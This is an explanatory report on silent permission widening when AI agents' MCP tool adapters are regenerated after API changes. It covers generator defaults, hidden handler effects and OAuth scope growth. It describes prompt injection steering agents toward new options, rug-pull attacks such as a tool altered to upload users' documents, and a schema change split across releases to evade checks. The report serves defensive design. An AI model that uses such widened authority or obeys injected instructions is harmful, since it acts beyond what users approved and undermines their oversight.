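# Silent permission widening when AI agents' tool adapters are regenerated after API changes

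## What an adapter is and how its permissions can grow

An AI agent is a language model that acts on outside services, for example by opening tickets, querying databases or sending mail. The model only produces text. An adapter, also called a wrapper, is separate code that presents a service to the agent as a set of callable tools, turns the model's text into requests, and sends them to the service.

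When a service changes its API, the interface through which other programs use it, the adapters for that service may need to be updated. One way to update an adapter is regeneration, in which a code generator or an AI model produces a new version from the changed description of the API. The new version may let the agent do more than the old one did. An agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen through an adapter and the credentials the adapter holds. Permission widening is a change that gives the agent authority it lacked under the approved version.

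Most of the direct evidence on widening dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from ordinary software releases. Hardly anyone has recorded which of those releases were regenerated by a machine. The evidence is therefore about updates in general, but it is still relevant to regeneration because an agent encounters a new version in the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### The path of one tool call

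Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a code repository on GitHub. The agent reaches GitHub through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which is one kind of adapter. MCP is a standard by which servers offer tools to AI clients. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, already calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to tools.

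The client first requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a tool definition containing a name, a description and an input schema. The input schema is written in a notation called JSON Schema and specifies which arguments the tool accepts and which are required. A closed schema rejects any field it does not list, while an open one accepts unlisted fields. The client shows these definitions to the model, which has no other information about the tools.

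The model picks `create_repository` and proposes arguments, perhaps only a repository name. Some clients then ask the user for permission, at least the first time the model picks a given tool. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) point out in *ETDI*, a proposal for signing tool definitions, that the user bases this decision on a description nobody has verified. If the user agrees, the client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server.

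The adapter's handler, the function behind the tool, then builds a web request, fills in whatever the model left out and attaches a credential. The credential is often an OAuth access token, a string that represents a permission somebody granted earlier. Each token carries scopes, which are named permissions that each authorise a set of API operations. Under the standard set out in *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012), the owner of the data grants the scopes and the service enforces them. In this case, GitHub checks the token and creates the repository.

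Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, point out that the message from client to server carries the tool's name and arguments but does not identify the definition the model read or the version of the handler that will run. The adapter version that is live when the message arrives therefore determines what the call means.

An adapter that a machine can regenerate gets both its input schema and its handler from an API specification, usually in the OpenAPI format. The OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.1* defines how to list a service's addresses, operations, arguments and security requirements so that people and code generators can use the service without seeing its source code. A set of MCP tools can resemble such a document very closely. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) compares GitHub's specification for repository search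 with the matching tool in GitHub's own MCP server. Types and lists of permitted values carry over almost verbatim, and the handler passes the call straight to GitHub's API.

Mastouri and colleagues examined 116 official MCP servers and found that 88.6% relied wholly or partly on the vendor's existing web API, and 92% implemented their tools as bare wrappers. They excluded vendors without a documented web API, so the figures do not describe MCP servers in general. Such wrappers are still the norm for hosted services, though, and they do little to stop changes in the API from passing through.

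### Why the adapter is trusted code

Some designers deal with unreliable models by limiting what they can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a particularly strict version, the action-selector pattern, in which the model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. One example is a customer-service chatbot that can do little more than fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to a settings page. A prompt injection, meaning an instruction that an attacker plants in text the model reads, cannot make this agent do anything outside its predefined actions.

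That guarantee covers which action the model selects, but the adapter determines what the action does. Suppose the service adds an optional customer number to its API, and the regenerated order tool accepts it. The agent can now look up other people's orders, even though the list of actions hasn't grown. The adapter also holds the credential, so the model never needs to see it, and attaches it to whatever request the handler builds. The agent is therefore confined only as far as the adapter limits those requests.

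Formal verification shifts this dependence but does not remove it. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents with an enforcement core whose functions carry machine-checked proofs. In its running example, an agent may send a report only to Alice and only once. Before the mail tool runs, the core checks the recipient's address, where the text came from and how many sends remain. However, one assumption is that tools "perform only declared effects", and the proofs do not cover the code that passes calls from the core to the tools. If a new version of the mail tool also filed a copy in a shared archive, the checks would still pass and the theorems would still hold.

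*ZeroGate* (2026), a design for governed agent runtimes, uses a stricter check on outgoing requests. The adapter must rebuild a description of the action from the request itself, so it cannot simply repeat the fingerprint of what a person approved. This catches a request that differs from the approval but misses any side effect that the description omits, and the adapter still supplies that description.

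A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must behave correctly for its protections to hold. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the tool-execution layer and the issuing of credentials in this base. Adapters that run on the user's own machine require even more trust. *Agent libOS* (2026), another design for confining agents, notes that a local MCP server runs as native code under the host account. The protocol does not limit such a program to the tools it lists. Regenerating an adapter therefore replaces part of the trusted base with new code that inherits the trust someone gave the old code.

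### Five places where authority can grow

A new adapter version can add authority in five places. Some of these additions are much easier than others to see in the tool definitions, which are all that most clients have.

| Place | What changes | Visible in the tool definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Operations exposed | The adapter offers a tool it did not offer before | Yes |
| Scopes of the credential | The token authorises more API operations | No |
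| Arguments accepted | A tool takes a new argument, or a wider range of values for an old one | Yes, if the schema is accurate |
| Defaults for omitted arguments | Leaving an argument out now means something else | Only where the schema declares the default |
| Effects behind an unchanged interface | The same call does more | No |

New operations are the most conspicuous way an adapter's permissions can grow, and an adapter could add many of them. Mastouri and colleagues counted over 600 operations in GitHub's API and 51 tools in its MCP server. The generator's selection rules determine how many of the remaining operations become tools at the next regeneration.

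Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, lists the fields of a tool definition, and none of them is for scopes. The program usually cannot read the scopes from the token it holds either, because the token is an opaque string to it. Under OAuth, refreshing an expired token can only yield the same scopes or narrower ones, so broader access needs a fresh grant, unless the service starts to honour an old scope for more operations.

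An agent can do only what both the adapter offers and the token permits. If the token was too broad from the start, the adapter was the only limit, and a single new tool lets the agent use permissions the token already granted. A broader grant can also make more tools appear without a new adapter version, because MCP allows a server to show each caller only the tools that its scopes permit.

The best-documented case involves a tool's arguments. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, found it in Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the tool `execute_command` took a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` field that accepts any string. Every old call still worked, but the agent could now choose the interpreter, so someone who had restricted the permitted commands with one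 interpreter in mind no longer controlled what could run.

Ameur and colleagues call an argument authority-bearing when its value can redefine what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose identity the tool acts under, or how something runs. A `webhookUrl` qualifies, but a page size does not. The distinction depends on what the tool does with the value, so a field's name is only a clue. A schema can also widen without naming any new argument if it changes from closed to open and admits fields that no policy mentions.

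When the model omits an argument, the schema may declare which default value applies. Otherwise the "server decides", as Ameur and colleagues put it, and a reader of the definition cannot tell which value will apply. Kim and Kang give an example from GitHub's MCP server, which accepts a `create_repository` call with only a name in both version 1.3.0 and version 1.4.0. The older version creates a public repository and the newer one creates a private repository. That upgrade made the tool safer, so it did not widen permissions. If a regeneration changed the default from private to public, the same call would publish code that the user expected to keep private.

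Comparing tool definitions cannot reveal a change in behavior that leaves the definition the same. Kim and Kang compared two releases of the reference MCP server for Git, the version-control program, in which the relevant part of the tool definition was identical. The older release treated an argument as an option for Git and created a file, while the newer one refused the same argument. In DBHub, a database server, an older release changed data even in read-only mode, and a later one blocked the same call. These upgrades, too, were repairs, so they do not show authority growing over time, but they do show that two versions with the same definition can differ in what they let an agent do.

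An MCP server can optionally label a tool as read-only or destructive, and clients may use the label to decide whether to ask for confirmation. In March the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) restated that these labels are hints and enforce nothing, so a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. A label may also be wrong after a regeneration because nobody updated it.

The person who regenerates an adapter can detect more changes than the client can, because they can compare the old and new API specifications, the handler code and the scopes the adapter requests. They can find, for example, a changed default that the schema never declared. But if the service changes what an operation does without updating its specification, neither the specification nor the adapter's code will show the change.

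### When a widening is silent

A widening is silent when it takes effect without a prompt, an error or a failing check. Errors rarely reveal a widening. For example, a new optional argument is backward compatible, meaning that the new version still accepts every call the old one accepted, so tests made up of old calls still pass.

Whether the user is prompted again after a tool changes depends on the client. Bhatt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that once a user has approved a tool, standard MCP clients typically do not fetch its full definition again before each call to check for changes. If the tool keeps its name, the old approval may carry over.

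MCP provides a notice that the list of tools has changed. Since the July 2026 revision, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients get that notice only if they opt in, and each tool list includes a hint about how long a client may use a stored copy. The notice goes to software, so even if the server sends it properly, the widening is still silent unless the client asks a person about the change or checks it against a policy. A change made only in the handler doesn't alter the list, so it triggers no notice.

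*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of changes in the MCP ecosystem, found that the public registry of MCP servers does not keep versions of tool definitions, so nobody can detect a change in behaviour from its records. Among servers with more than one registered version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier. That figure covers more than permission widening, since a server can change its meaning without gaining authority. The census also found that 4.2% had moved to a different host, with no mechanism for telling clients that had already installed them.

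### Honest drift and rug pulls

Some widening is deliberate. In a rug pull, a provider waits until users have approved a tool and then alters it to do harm. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate this with an invented wallpaper program that asks for internet access and permission to change the desktop background. Weeks later, without changing the name or version number, the provider alters the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. Shen and colleagues include rug pulls in their catalogue, which is limited to threats that someone has carried out in a laboratory or in real use.

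Honest drift is permission widening that nobody intends as an attack. It can happen when a maintainer adds a feature, as Desktop Commander's apparently did with `shell`. Regeneration should mostly produce honest drift. The service adds a parameter for its human customers, the generator copies it into the input schema, and nobody considers whether an agent should have it.

A version check has to deal with both well-meant and malicious changes, and it cannot tell them apart, because a new `shell` field looks the same whatever the motive. Even a field added in good faith can be exploited by someone else, since an attacker's instruction in a web page or an email can steer the agent towards the new option. Kim and Kang make a similar point about deployment, where a routine rollback or a hostile operator can send the same call to the same wrong handler, and that handler may itself be a legitimate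 release.

An attacker can also avoid suspicion by spreading a schema change over two releases. Ameur and colleagues describe a provider that first opens the schema to undeclared fields, which resembles ordinary looseness, and in a later release declares the field it wanted from the start. A check that allows small, innocent-looking changes will pass both steps.

The maintainer's intent does affect what evidence a check can accept. An honest maintainer's statement that an argument is harmless is useful, but a dishonest maintainer can make the same statement as part of an attack, and a check has no way to distinguish the two. Ameur and colleagues therefore accept such labels only from the client's own records and treat any argument without one as authority-bearing. This leads to extra questions about harmless changes. A cryptographic signature does not solve this problem, because it establishes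 who published a version, and in a rug pull the publisher is the attacker.

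## What generators do when an API specification changes

Generators that write an adapter from an API specification usually turn every operation in it into a tool, unless somebody tells them otherwise.

### AutoMCP, step by step

Mastouri and colleagues built a generator called AutoMCP to test whether an OpenAPI document alone is enough to produce a working MCP server. The baseline version takes two inputs, the specification and a folder for the output. It makes one tool per operation, where an operation is an HTTP method, such as GET (normally a read) or DELETE, applied to one of the service's addresses. Vendors often call this an endpoint. The program runs in five steps:

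1. It loads the specification and works out the base URL, the address at which every request starts. In an OpenAPI 3.0 document, this is the first entry in the list of servers.
2. It replaces each cross-reference with the text it points to, repairs common faults such as duplicate operation names, and lists all the operations.
3. It reads which credentials the service accepts and writes a settings file with a blank for each. If the service uses OAuth, it also writes a small login program that obtains access tokens.
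4. For each operation, it extracts the parameters, writes a handler, derives an input schema and registers the tool.
5. It saves the settings file and the server code.

The maintainer then fills in the credentials and can start the server.

If the service adds ten operations and the maintainer runs AutoMCP again, the server gains ten tools, because step 4 goes through every operation the new document lists. AutoMCP doesn't take the previous adapter as input, so no step can detect that these ten are new. If the maintainer supplies the same API key as before, the new tools can do whatever that key allows. Changed parameters also go undetected, because step 4 rebuilds every schema from scratch. If the list of servers is reordered so that a different one comes first, every tool will start sending its requests there, because step 1 always takes the first entry.

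GitHub's specification in the AutoMCP test set lists 1,114 operations, so a baseline run would produce more than twenty times as many tools as GitHub's own MCP server offers.

### An invented example

Version 1 of an invented API for managing invoices has three operations. `listInvoices` and `getInvoice` read invoices, and `createDraft` prepares a new one. `createDraft` takes an optional `notify` argument, false by default, that controls whether the service emails the customer about the draft. Creating a draft requires the narrow scope `invoices.draft`.

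Version 2 adds `sendInvoice` and `deleteInvoice`. It gives `createDraft` an optional `webhook_url`, where the service posts the invoice's details, and changes the default for `notify` to true. `createDraft` now requires the broader scope `invoices.write`, which also covers sending and deleting. `getInvoice` now emails the customer whenever someone opens an invoice, but this change is not in the specification.

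A generator that loads every endpoint produces these two tool lists:

| Version 1 | Version 2 | What is new for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| `listInvoices()` | `listInvoices()` | Nothing |
| `getInvoice(invoice_id)` | `getInvoice(invoice_id)` | Every read emails the customer |
| `createDraft(customer_id, amount, notify=false)` | `createDraft(customer_id, amount, notify=true, webhook_url)` | Invoice details can go to any address, and a call that omits `notify` emails the customer |
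| | `sendInvoice(invoice_id)` | It can issue invoices |
| | `deleteInvoice(invoice_id)` | It can destroy records |

The agent could already email customers in version 1 by setting `notify` to true. The new default changes what happens when the model leaves the argument out, which it may well do if the user only asked for a draft.

Only the scope change is likely to cause an error. The old access token lacks `invoices.write`, so `createDraft` fails until someone grants that scope. A user who approves the new scope just to get drafts working again also authorises the agent to send and delete invoices.

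### Which operations become tools

FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers, turns every endpoint into a tool by default. A developer can add rules that match endpoints by method, address or tag. FastMCP applies the first rule that fits, and endpoints that match no rule still become tools. With rules that exclude only administrative endpoints, `sendInvoice` and `deleteInvoice` would therefore become tools. If the developer adds a final rule that excludes everything else, new endpoints don't become tools until somebody lists them. FastMCP's maintainers advise against mirroring a whole API, but their reason is that models perform better with a curated set of tools.

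Other products have the same default. LiteLLM's *MCP from OpenAPI Specs* describes a gateway that loads all endpoints and accepts optional lists of allowed and disallowed tools. OpenAPI MCP Server, an open-source project, loads all endpoints by default, but the user can have it load only the endpoints on an explicit list, or a few general tools instead.

Speakeasy, a company that generates client libraries and MCP servers, lets developers exclude operations in the specification itself. *Generating MCP servers from OpenAPI* (Haidar, 2025) explains that the generator skips any operation with a custom `disabled` marker set to true. The marker defaults to false, so an operation that nobody has considered becomes a tool. Developers can also label operations and start the server with only some labels active, for example `read` for all GET operations. Speakeasy calls these labels scopes, but they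 filter the tool list and do not limit the access token.

When operations are selected by pattern, any later operation that fits the pattern also joins the tool list. Aklivity's *OpenAPI Specs as Tools* describes rules that pick every operation with a given tag, or every operation whose name starts with `search_`.

A few products instead expose only GET operations by default. MCPGen, a Python generator, rates these as low risk and withholds the rest. A product from the software company Progress also leaves out non-GET operations if the developer configures no routes, according to the company's *Configure routes*. Both products use the HTTP method as a guide to risk. By convention a GET request only reads, but services don't have to follow the convention, so version 2 of `getInvoice` would count as a low-risk read even though it sends emails.

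MCPGen can also compare a new specification with a stored baseline. The check fails if a tool has disappeared or its contract has changed, but a new tool produces only a warning. That makes sense for catching broken integrations, but for permissions an added tool matters at least as much as a removed one.

This is how the main policies would treat version 2 of the invoice API, assuming the access token allows the calls:

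| Policy | `sendInvoice` and `deleteInvoice` | New behavior of `createDraft` | Emails from `getInvoice` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load every endpoint | Exposed | Exposed | Sent |
| Exclude by marker | Exposed until someone marks them | Exposed | Sent |
| Allow only the three old names | Not exposed | Exposed | Sent |
| Expose only GET operations | Not exposed | Not exposed, as in version 1 | Sent |
| Offer one general tool | Reachable | Reachable | Sent |

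None of the policies stops the emails, because they all choose among operations using what the specification declares.

### One tool that can call everything

Using one tool per endpoint is awkward for large APIs because each tool definition takes up part of the limited text a model can read at once. Cloudflare's API has more than 2,500 endpoints, and the company estimates that full definitions for all of them would take about 1.17 million tokens, the units in which models process text. Its MCP server instead has two main tools, which together take about 1,000 tokens. The agent uses `search` to look through the OpenAPI document and `execute` to run JavaScript that sends requests to the API.

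*Code Mode*, Carey's post introducing this server, says that when Cloudflare adds products, the agent can find and call them with "no new tool definitions". This saves the maintainers work but removes the most visible sign that permissions have widened. A client that compares the tool lists before and after will find the same tools with the same schemas, even though the tools now reach more operations.

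The access token is then the main limit on what an agent can do. Users select permissions when they connect, and Cloudflare restricts the token to those permissions. If the API refuses a call because a scope is missing, Cloudflare's server asks the client to authorise again with that scope added. Calling a new endpoint therefore leads to a new authorisation request only if the endpoint needs a scope the token lacks. In the invoice example, an agent that already held `invoices.write` could delete invoices as soon as the service offered the operation.

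Stainless, another company that generates client libraries and MCP servers, moved to general tools in stages. In 2025 its servers exposed all endpoints by default, though a setting could make exposure opt-in (*Generate an MCP server*). Stainless then added an optional mode with three tools, one of which could call any endpoint (*MCP dynamic tools*, 2025). Clark (2026) announced in *MCP servers now support Code Mode only* that the company had replaced both approaches with one tool that searches documentation and another that executes code.

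That change shows that a new generator version can widen an adapter even when the API stays the same. Suppose a customer had opted in five endpoints in 2025 and regenerated the adapter in February 2026. The new adapter would contain a code tool, and the agent would stay limited to those five endpoints only if the rules for that tool included the old restriction. Stainless lets customers store such rules. If the rules block only the billing and admin resources, the agent could call every other method, including any added to the API later.

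General tools may become common outside these two companies. Cloudflare's *Build a search and execute MCP server* describes an experimental helper that exposes any large OpenAPI service through the same two tools.

### Compiling an adapter or reading the specification live

Some adapters contain tools generated in advance, while others generate their tools each time they start. Taskade, which makes project-management software, generates its adapter's tools in advance. *Turn Any REST API into MCP Tools in 5 Minutes* (Xie) describes how developers download the latest specification, generate a file of tools, commit it to version control and publish the package, repeating this when the API changes. A reviewer can see every new tool as added lines in that file before users install the package.

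Compiling an adapter gives people a chance to review it, but doesn't ensure that anyone does. According to Stainless' *MCP servers designed for agents, accuracy, and token-efficiency*, a change to the OpenAPI document triggers regeneration automatically. Amazon is more cautious with a set of AI-written tools for diagnosing warehouse alarms. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a corrected tool goes live only after it passes tests on unseen cases and a manual review. Those tools come from written procedures rather than an API specification, but the same release rule would work for regenerated adapters.

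openapi-mcp-bridge has no compiled adapter to review. It reads the specification when it starts and creates the tools in memory, so an update takes only a restart. AWS Labs publishes a server that also creates its tools dynamically. If such a server reads the specification from a web address that the vendor controls, the vendor can add a tool to a customer's agent by publishing a new document. The adapter's code and version number stay the same. Pinning, which means accepting only the exact version that someone approved, would therefore have to cover the specification as well as the package.

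Notion, which makes note-taking software, combines the two approaches in its open-source MCP server. The server builds its tools at startup, but from an OpenAPI file inside the package, so the tools normally change only with a new release. According to Notion's *CLAUDE.md*, a guidance file for AI coding assistants, developers add an endpoint by editing only the OpenAPI file.

Version 2.0.0 of the server is a rare documented case of an adapter whose generated tools changed along with the API. Notion lists three removed tools and seven new ones, bringing the total from 19 to 22. That total is correct if `retrieve-a-database`, which is listed both as new and as "still available", already existed. Three of the new tools replace the removed ones. `move-page`, which moves a page to a different parent, has no predecessor on the list.

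Notion tells users they need no code changes because AI clients will find the new tools automatically. The installation settings it recommends name the package without a version number, so users can end up running a later release than the one they first approved. Whether the agent can move pages still depends on its token. Notion suggests a read-only token for security-conscious users, which should prevent moves, but a token with broad write access might allow them without any new grant.

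Users have less control over when a hosted adapter changes, because the provider runs the software. Notion also generates its hosted server's tools from OpenAPI schemas, and it can change those tools without waiting for users to upgrade. Cloudflare's hosted server uses a fixed release of the specification, which its developers update by pull request, a proposed code change that others can review. Using a fixed release probably limits what `search` can find more than what `execute` can call, since the agent's code supplies the address of each request.

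### Hand selection is a permission decision

Mastouri and colleagues measured which operations developers choose to include when they write adapters by hand. They started with the 345 servers in Anthropic's official catalogue in July 2025 and removed, among others, entries without real code and projects with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, which left 116. Two researchers independently traced each tool from its handler to the first outside service it contacted.

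Of the 87 servers whose tools all call the vendor's web API, 80 (92%) are bare wrappers. A bare wrapper fills in a request, sends it and returns the answer, with only routine additions such as authentication and error handling.

For 42 servers, the vendor also published an OpenAPI document, so the researchers could compare the tools with the full list of operations. The median server exposed 19% of them. The median was 68% for APIs with at most 25 operations and 6% for those with more than 300. These percentages are estimates because GPT-4.1 did most of the matching, and on ten servers that the researchers had matched by hand, it chose exactly the right operations for 78% of tools.

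The servers tended to leave out the more dangerous operations. Across the 42 APIs, they exposed about 7% of DELETE operations, 6% of operations for managing authorisation and 4% for managing users, compared with 73% of analytics operations. Mastouri and colleagues interpret this as deliberate curation, but some developers may have left out operations only because no customer had asked for them. Either way, the agent has no tool for the missing operations, so the selection works as a permission decision, even if the developer never thought of it as one or wrote it down.

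Regeneration can undo that decision. Only about 4.5% of the sampled servers used OpenAPI generation. If the maintainers of the rest switched to a generator that loads every endpoint, the median server would go from exposing 19% of its vendor's operations to exposing all of them. This is a projection from the defaults, since the study did not follow any server through such a switch. Users might also struggle to trim the new tool list, because 73.6% of the 87 servers had no setting for choosing which tools to load.

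The obvious remedy is to store the selection where the generator will read it. Haidar points out that developers would otherwise have to repeat their manual edits after every regeneration. But if a developer puts a `disabled` marker in the specification and the API team later replaces the file with a fresh export, the marker may disappear and the tool will come back. Speakeasy can also apply changes to the specification from a separate file, called an overlay, which would survive the replacement.

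The stored rule must also handle operations added after it was written. Xie shows two ways to filter Taskade's tools. One is a list of permitted names, which leaves out anything new. The other is a function that rejects DELETE operations and administrative addresses and accepts everything else, so it would admit `sendInvoice`. The same problem arises in products where people choose tools on a screen. In TrueFoundry, an administrator supplies a specification and then selects tools, and the product regenerates the tools when someone updates the specification. The administrator's original choices cannot cover an operation added in that update.

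AutoMCP's full version filters operations based on what developers usually omit. It targets six categories: authorisation, authentication, settings, user management, deprecated operations and destructive operations. It removes an operation only if all of its labels fall into those categories. GPT-4.1 assigns many of the labels from the tags in the specification, and an operation with an unfamiliar tag is labelled "Other" and kept. `deleteInvoice` would probably be kept too, because Mastouri and colleagues place invoices under inventory management, which the filter keeps. In their test, the filter removed 18% of operations, while the median human developer had left out 81%.

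The full version of AutoMCP also combines an operation that lists items with one that fetches a single item, producing one tool with an optional identifier. This could widen an existing tool's access. For example, if version 1 of an API can only fetch one customer by number and version 2 adds a list of all customers, the regenerated tool would return the whole list when called without a number.

### When the generator repairs the specification

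Mastouri and colleagues also tested whether generated tools work. They generated servers for 77 APIs and ran a sample of 2,190 tools against the live services, using Claude as the client. The baseline version succeeded for 76% of the tools. A tool succeeded if it loaded, the service accepted the request and the intended effect occurred. They did not test for additional effects, so a `getInvoice` tool that also emailed the customer would have passed.

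Most failures came from faults in the specification that affected a whole API, such as missing authentication details. A component called SpecFix tries to repair these faults before generation. It compares the specification with the vendor's online documentation and applies fixed rules to find mismatches in authentication, base URLs and required headers (extra fields sent with a request). GPT-4.1 then checks whether each mismatch is real and writes a small correction. With these repairs, the success rate rose to 94.2%.

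Automated repair can therefore change authentication, and much of the improvement came from such changes. All 81 sampled GitHub tools failed before the repair and worked afterward. The same was true of all 151 tools for the payment company Stripe. In both cases the fault was a wrong or missing authentication declaration. The repair added no operations, so a comparison of tool names would show no difference between an adapter that could do almost nothing and one that could operate a payment account.

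Three of the 19 corrections to real faults were wrong, although all 19 produced valid OpenAPI documents. In one case, the model replaced a custom identity header with a standard access token. In the other two, it could not find the service's real address and filled in `https://api.example.com`. That domain is reserved for documentation, so the error only broke the tools. A plausible address belonging to someone else would be more serious, because the handler sends its credentials to whatever address the specification gives.

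SpecFix also broke ten working tools after inferring that their endpoints needed authentication. Mastouri and colleagues describe these repairs as too restrictive. The repairs did not give the agent more authority, but they show that the repair step can change an adapter that had no fault.

The risk to arguments seems smaller. SpecFix does not correct parameter types, and it is designed to leave everything outside the reported fault unchanged. However, it can add a missing header. If the correction declares that header as a parameter, the generator might expose it to the model as a new argument. The baseline version also repairs undefined parameters in addresses, which could have the same result.

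An adapter generated with SpecFix also depends on the vendor's documentation and on how the model evaluates mismatches. If either changes, a second run on the same specification could produce a different adapter. SpecFix records the changes it makes, so a reviewer can at least check for new credentials, addresses and headers before generating the code.

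## How OAuth scopes become broader

An adapter that logs in through OAuth has to request specific scopes, so someone has to work out which ones its tools need. Regenerating the adapter may make that list longer. Whether a person must approve the longer list depends on how the adapter obtains its token, and several common arrangements don't require approval.

### Deriving scopes from a specification

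The OpenAPI Initiative's *Describing API Security* explains that a specification can set security requirements for a whole API or for a single operation. Speakeasy's OpenAPI guide notes that each OAuth requirement includes a list of scopes. If an operation has several requirements, a request only has to meet one of them, but it must meet every condition within that requirement, according to Redocly's *security* reference page.

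Suppose the invoice API's two read operations accept either `invoices.read` or `invoices.write`. A generator picks one accepted scope for each operation it exposes and requests the union of those scopes. For version 1, that could be `invoices.read` and `invoices.draft`. Version 2 requires `invoices.write` for drafts, so the generator could request `invoices.read` and `invoices.write`, or `invoices.write` alone. Even `invoices.write` alone gives the agent more authority than the two version 1 scopes did.

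All the tools share one token, so if the generator exposes a single operation that needs a broad scope, every request from every tool will carry that scope.

Many specifications lack the information needed to derive scopes. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined 1,263 specifications from the APIs.guru collection and found that the security field mostly describes how to log in and seldom what the login permits. A generator working from such a specification has to get its scopes elsewhere, such as from the vendor's documentation or a maintainer who types them in.

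Google publishes more precise data. Xu collected its descriptions of 517 APIs, which contain 23,852 methods (Google's term for operations). Of the 23,603 methods with at least one scope, 46.0% list several, and the longest list has 73. Any one of the listed scopes is enough to call the method, and Google lets the developer choose. A generator that always took the first scope would request a different one if Google reordered the list. Copying the whole list into a single OpenAPI requirement would be worse, because the adapter would request every scope on the list, up to 73, when it needs only one.

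### What requires a new approval

In the usual OAuth flow, the adapter sends the user's browser to the authorization server, the part of the service that issues tokens, with a list of scopes. The server identifies the user and obtains a decision on whether to grant access. If access is granted, the server returns a code, which the adapter exchanges for an access token. The adapter often also gets a refresh token, which it can later exchange for new access tokens without involving the user.

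Refreshing an access token cannot add a scope to the original grant. Hardt writes that the refresh request "MUST NOT include any scope not originally granted by the resource owner". If the adapter names no scopes in the request, it gets the ones the owner granted, and any replacement refresh token must have the same scope as the old one. So if the user granted only `invoices.draft` and the regenerated adapter needs `invoices.write`, the adapter must request a new grant from the authorization server.

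However, a refresh can produce a more powerful access token than the one the adapter was using. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026), a draft extension to the standard, gives the example of a user who approves three scopes: access to a profile, reading payments and making payments. The server first issues an access token for the profile alone, but the refresh token covers all three scopes, so the client can later get a token for making payments without prompting the user again. OAuth has no standard way to tell the client that the two tokens differ in scope, and Parecki proposes a new field for this.

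An access token may show only some of the scopes in the user's grant. A payment tool added when an adapter is regenerated could therefore work immediately, even though the previous version never held a token for payments. The user did approve the payment scope, but possibly when no tool used it. Anyone comparing two adapter versions should start from the scopes in the grant rather than those in the current access token.

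Even a new grant does not always involve a person. Hardt allows the authorization server to decide "by asking the resource owner or by establishing approval via other means". The server may also issue different scopes from those the adapter requested, as long as it tells the adapter. If the adapter requests no scopes, the server either refuses the request or applies a default. The provider can change which scopes future logins receive by changing that default.

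### Widening without a prompt

The simplest way for an agent's permissions to widen silently is for its token to be too broad from the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses GitHub's MCP server as an example. A classic access token with the `repo` scope gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work on any repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. If regenerating the adapter adds another tool that `repo` covers, the agent can use it immediately. GitHub also offers tokens restricted to one repository, but the user's next task may be to fix code or work in a different repository, so the broad token is tempting.

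Administrator pre-consent, one of the "other means" of approval, lets a company administrator approve an application's scopes for all employees in advance. Employees then log in without seeing a list of scopes. If the administrator approved more scopes than the first adapter version requested, a later version can request the rest without a prompt. A scope outside the approved set should still need a new decision from the administrator.

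A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, so no user approves its token requests. Under OAuth's client credentials grant, the program proves its identity with its own secret and receives a token. Nobody sees a consent screen, because the owner of the data arranged the access beforehand. A regenerated adapter can request more scopes the next time it asks for a token, and the server can grant them if the earlier arrangement covers them. Adapters that use a static API key usually don't request scopes.

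Scope requests may be less common in practice than the standards suggest. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,973 live remote servers. About 30% used OAuth, 29% used static tokens or keys, and 41% exposed their tools without any authentication. Most of the unauthenticated servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations. Still, on about 70% of all the servers, a client connects without any OAuth step in which a user could notice a longer list of scopes.

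OAuth can also hide a widening when access depends on two grants. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail, and 81 of them held a second grant for an outside service. A Notion MCP server, for example, checks the client's token and then calls Notion with a separate token. The first token controls who can use the server, and the second determines what the agent can do in Notion. If the second grant becomes broader, the client's token doesn't change.

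### Starting with few scopes and adding more

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, advises clients to start with few scopes and request more when an operation needs them. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced this incremental consent in the November 2025 version. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses with a 401 error, which should list the scopes the client needs.
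2. The client requests those scopes. If the error lists none, it requests every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list that the server publishes.
3. When a later call needs more, the server refuses with a 403 error that should name the scopes for that operation.
4. The client adds these to the scopes it requested before, seeks authorisation for the combined set and tries the call again.

The fallback in step 2 limits access only if the published list of scopes is short. Maintainers are supposed to publish only the scopes needed for basic use, but a generator could easily include every scope that any exposed operation needs. Each regeneration that added operations could then lengthen the list, and new users would grant everything on it at their first login. Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. The protocol keeps the fallback anyway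 because general-purpose clients rarely know enough about a service to choose scopes themselves.

Step 4 broadens the grant. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the instruction to keep earlier scopes as one of the July clarifications. Without it, a client that requested only the missing scope could lose access to everything else. But no step in the procedure removes a scope. If a user approves reading in March and writing in May, and a regeneration in June drops the writing tool, the client will still include the writing scope in its next request. The combined set also starts from the scopes the client *requested*, so it can include a scope the user once refused.

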